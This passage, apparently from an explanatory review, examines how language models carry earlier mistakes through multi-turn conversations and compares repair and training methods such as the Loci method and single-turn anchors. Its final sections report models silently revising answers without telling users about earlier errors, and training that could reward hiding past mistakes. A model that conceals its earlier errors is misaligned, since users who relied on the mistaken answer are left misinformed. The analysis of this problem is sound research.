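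Short histories work because many messages don't depend on old replies. In this sample, 36.4% of the users' later messages were self-contained requests, and another 30.5% gave feedback concrete enough to act on, such as "Use Python instead of Java". The remaining 33.1% referred back without saying what to change. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working." Answering that requires the reply that listed the references, but it may not require any of the others.

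GPT-5's preferences don't measure how often a model corrected a false statement. In a separate check that comes closer to measuring this, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that an earlier reply had harmed the new one in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). In one case, the user asked GPT-5.2 to switch to a different method of plotting data, and it carried over a setting that broke the new code.

The researchers then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This is evidence against context length as the cause. But the result was partly guaranteed, since a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in the conversation, and some cases would probably have disappeared on any second attempt.

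Suresh and colleagues found that removing every reply helped with video clues. In text conversations, it fixed about half of the failures but turned one in seven successes into failures. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide, for each message, whether to include GPT-5.2's old replies in its input. This kept over 99% of the full-history performance with 87% of the tokens, a much smaller reduction than the summaries gave.

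A more selective repair would remove only the harmful replies. Li and colleagues could improve some text conversations by replacing a single reply. In about two thirds of these, more than one such edit helped, so a repair that stops after finding one bad reply could miss others. They found the helpful edits by trying them and scoring the results against the right answer, which a chat product doesn't have.

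### Telling the model to rebuild its answer

Another approach leaves the transcript alone and asks the model to discard what it had assumed. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with two Gemini 2.5 models on writing, planning and coding tasks. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this is a board meeting. When the user explains that the review is about why a product rollout failed, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone meant for the board.

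In a small experiment, an ordinary clarification led to success in 17.5% of cases. When the researchers also told the model to drop its earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request, success rose to 27.5%, and their measure of leftovers from the old interpretation fell from 0.100 to zero. This supports the idea that models tend to patch an old answer when they should start again. But most attempts still failed, so it is only weak evidence that the instruction works as a remedy. In the video test, an instruction to ignore earlier answers didn't help.

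Here, summaries raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but they also increased the leftovers from 0.177 to 0.228. The researchers found that 62.5% of the summaries had turned an open question into a settled one. Huang and colleagues' summaries may have done less harm because they replaced only the model's replies, not the user's words.

### Finding the misreading

A model can sometimes repair a mistake it can't find. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tested repair separately by telling the model which step was wrong. The model rewrote that step and continued from there. The new step was often identical to the old one, so the researchers had the model try again until it wrote something different.

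In a conversation, nobody supplies the location. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that estimates the location from the user's rejection. Loci works on a list of the constraints that the model has taken from the conversation, which in the flight example are "before 6 p.m.", "Midway" and "under $300".

After a rejection, Loci considers every other flight that the user might want. For each flight, it multiplies one number per constraint:

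- *ρ* if the flight fits the constraint, where *ρ* is the assumed chance that the model recorded the constraint correctly
- (1 − *ρ*)*q* if it doesn't fit, where *q* reflects how likely a misreading would be to produce that particular constraint

Dividing each product by the total gives a probability for each flight, if all flights were equally likely at the start. The suspicion score of a constraint is the combined probability of the flights it rules out. Suppose *ρ* is 0.9, *q* is 1 for simplicity, and four flights remain.

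| Flight | Constraints it breaks | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., Midway, $280 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 8 p.m., Midway, $290 | Time | 0.081 | 32% |
| 3 p.m., Midway, $350 | Price | 0.081 | 32% |
| 7 p.m., O'Hare, $240 | Time and airport | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 4% |

The time constraint scores 68%, the price 32% and the airport 4%. The scores add up to more than 100% because the O'Hare flight counts against two constraints, which is how Loci allows for several errors at once.

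Loci then compares each constraint's score with two thresholds. If they are 40% and 80%, it keeps constraints that score below 40%, deletes those that score 80% or more, and asks the user about the rest. Here it asks whether the flight has to leave before 6 p.m. The user says no, so Loci deletes that constraint and continues the search with the airport and price constraints intact.

| | Reset | Replies deleted | Selective repair |
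|---|---|---|---|
| The misreading, "before 6 p.m." | Removed | Removed, but could recur | Removed after one question |
| "Not before 6 p.m." | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The $300 limit | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| The choice of Midway | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| The bag fee | Lost | Lost | Kept |

Selective repair can lose information too. If Loci had deleted the price limit without asking, the model might have proposed flights the user can't afford until it asked about the price again.

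Morosini and colleagues tested Loci mainly on Twenty Questions, in which the model identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. They first planted misreadings so that they knew where the errors were. When each answer had a 50% chance of being misread, the error Loci ranked as most likely was real 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method.

Llama 3.1 8B then asked its own questions and made its own mistakes, while another copy played the user. After a wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges with Loci, 20.2 when it checked constraints backward from the most recent, and 41.8 after a restart. In each of four subject areas, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer exchanges than the best alternative.

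The researchers also asked Llama itself to rank the constraints most likely to be wrong. When both methods checked every suspected constraint with the user, Loci needed 41.1% fewer exchanges on average than Llama. A model that misread an answer may misread it again when looking for the error, so a separate program may be better at finding it.

The advantage was smaller in dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels, where Loci needed 2.6 exchanges and a restart needed 3.2. Deleting suspects without asking worked even better in these dialogues, because a single question could recover a lost requirement. The case for careful repair is therefore strongest when the conversation holds information that is hard to replace.

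Loci requires a finite list of possible answers that includes the right one, and a goal that stays the same, so it suits choosing a flight better than writing an essay. It also starts only after a visible failure, such as a rejected proposal, so it can't act on errors that the user doesn't notice.

### Training with the complete request as a guide

Two training methods use a model's better performance on complete requests to improve its answers when requests come in pieces.

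In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors. They collect conversations in which the user supplies a math problem piece by piece, and keep those where the model does better with the complete problem in one message. The model then writes several final replies to each conversation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is:

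score = *V* + *A*/*G*

*V* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and *G* is the number of replies in the group. *A*, the anchor, measures how likely the original model would be to write the reply given only the complete problem. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. If a three-token reply had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, *A* would be the cube root of 0.432, or about 0.76. In a group of eight, that reply would score 1.09 if its answer were right and 0.09 if it were wrong.

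The anchor should penalize material that comes only from the model's earlier replies. For example, the complete version of the physical therapy problem doesn't mention insurance, so a reply that subtracts the invented insurance payment would get a low anchor score.

The table shows the four models' average accuracy in percent. In the last column, the user starts with wrong figures and corrects them later.

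| Training | Math in pieces | Code in pieces | Math with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 26.1 | 66.8 |
| Rewarding right answers only | 72.2 | 29.7 | 76.8 |
| Right answers and anchor | 78.1 | 34.1 | 77.6 |

When users corrected themselves, nearly all of the gain came from rewarding right answers, and the anchor added less than a point. The anchor mattered more on code, which this training didn't include. Training with the anchor alone did about as well as the full method on math, so it could be useful for tasks with no automatic way to check answers.

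Chen and colleagues also checked whether the training had reduced copying. The trained models' final answers still closely resembled the previous reply in conversations that the untrained model had got right, but less so in those it had got wrong. So the models seem to have learned to copy more selectively. In a separate test with a simulated user, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 44.3% to 65.4% on math problems given in pieces and fell from 78.2% to 75.4% on complete problems.

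*Found in Conversation* combines this idea with an attempt to prevent the first error. In the first stage of training, the model practices asking for missing facts and waiting to answer until the request is complete. It also learns from its own correct answers to requests that are already complete.

In the second stage, one copy of the model receives the conversation and a frozen copy of the original receives the complete request. For every token of the final answer, training moves the first copy's probabilities closer to the second's. This gives far more detailed guidance than a single score for the whole reply.

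Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.7% on math problems given in pieces before training, 55.6% after the first stage and 71.7% after both. The final score was about the same as its original 71.5% on complete problems. In the second stage, the model read its own earlier replies from the conversation. When the researchers used prewritten replies instead, it reached only 60.0%. Telling models to wait for every necessary value, without training them, lowered accuracy in three of the five and raised it in two.

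The skill carried over to database queries and software commands after extra training on 45 to 201 examples. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on the queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on the commands. On the commands, two other models ended up above their original scores for complete requests because the extra training had fixed formatting mistakes, so some of the gain on that task was unrelated to conversation.

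The researchers also had the simulated user state false values and correct them later. The trained Llama got 139 of 200 conversations right, compared with 142 on the same problems without false values. The test covered only 20 problems, each run ten times, and there is no score for the untrained model.

A model that waits for the facts also has fewer errors to correct later, so the method may work largely by keeping errors out of the transcript. That helps with incomplete requests but does little for someone who asks when a bridge opened, because the question is already complete and the model has no reason to wait. Training on examples that contain mistakes and corrections targets that problem more directly, and it greatly reduced the blind spot in a small model.

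### Missing knowledge and silent repairs

None of these methods supplies knowledge that the model lacks. If a model answers 1932 in every new conversation, deleting its old replies won't make it answer 1937. In the trivia tests, a new conversation corrected at most 5% of the errors that remained after a second request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor has the same limit, because it can only guide a model toward what the model can already do with the complete request. A model that doesn't know the date needs a source, such as a search result or one supplied by the user.

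A model can also correct its response without the user learning that anything was wrong. Lin and colleagues measured acknowledgment and revision separately after the user clarified a request.

| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

On writing tasks, at least 10.3% of replies must have revised the answer without acknowledging the correction. On coding tasks, at least 7.1% must have acknowledged it without revising the answer. The users in this test already knew about the misunderstanding, so a silent revision did them little harm, but it does more harm when the user has already relied on the mistake.

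Removing a model's earlier replies from its context can stop it from repeating an error, but the model then can't warn the user about the error in those replies. In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, a user asked Qwen3-4B for a research paper on novels with child narrators. The paper it wrote included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then asked for an abstract. The model listed the two novels again when its earlier reply was in its context, and left them out when that reply was removed. The second abstract was better, but the user still had a paper with the error in it and no warning.

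Training may also discourage a model from admitting mistakes. The anchor rewards replies that would be likely if the model had seen only the complete request. "My earlier total was wrong" would be very unlikely in that case, because there would be no earlier total. *Found in Conversation* trains the model to match answers that were also written from the complete request alone. Both methods could therefore teach a model to give the right answer without admitting the earlier mistake, and neither method's accuracy scores would show this.

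Developers can design a system to admit its mistakes. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a design in which a small model starts a reply and a larger one finishes it. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default adds a sentence that begins with "Correction:". Two other modes handle the mistake more smoothly, one by changing course naturally and the other by using humor.

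Models sometimes admit errors without such a rule. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's old replies with unrelated text, the model wrote to one user that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologized. It could do this because the unrelated text was still in the transcript. Lin and colleagues suggest that assistants keep a record of which assumptions are tentative, confirmed or invalidated. An assistant that marked 1932 as withdrawn could stop using the date in its calculations and still tell the user which earlier answers depended on it.
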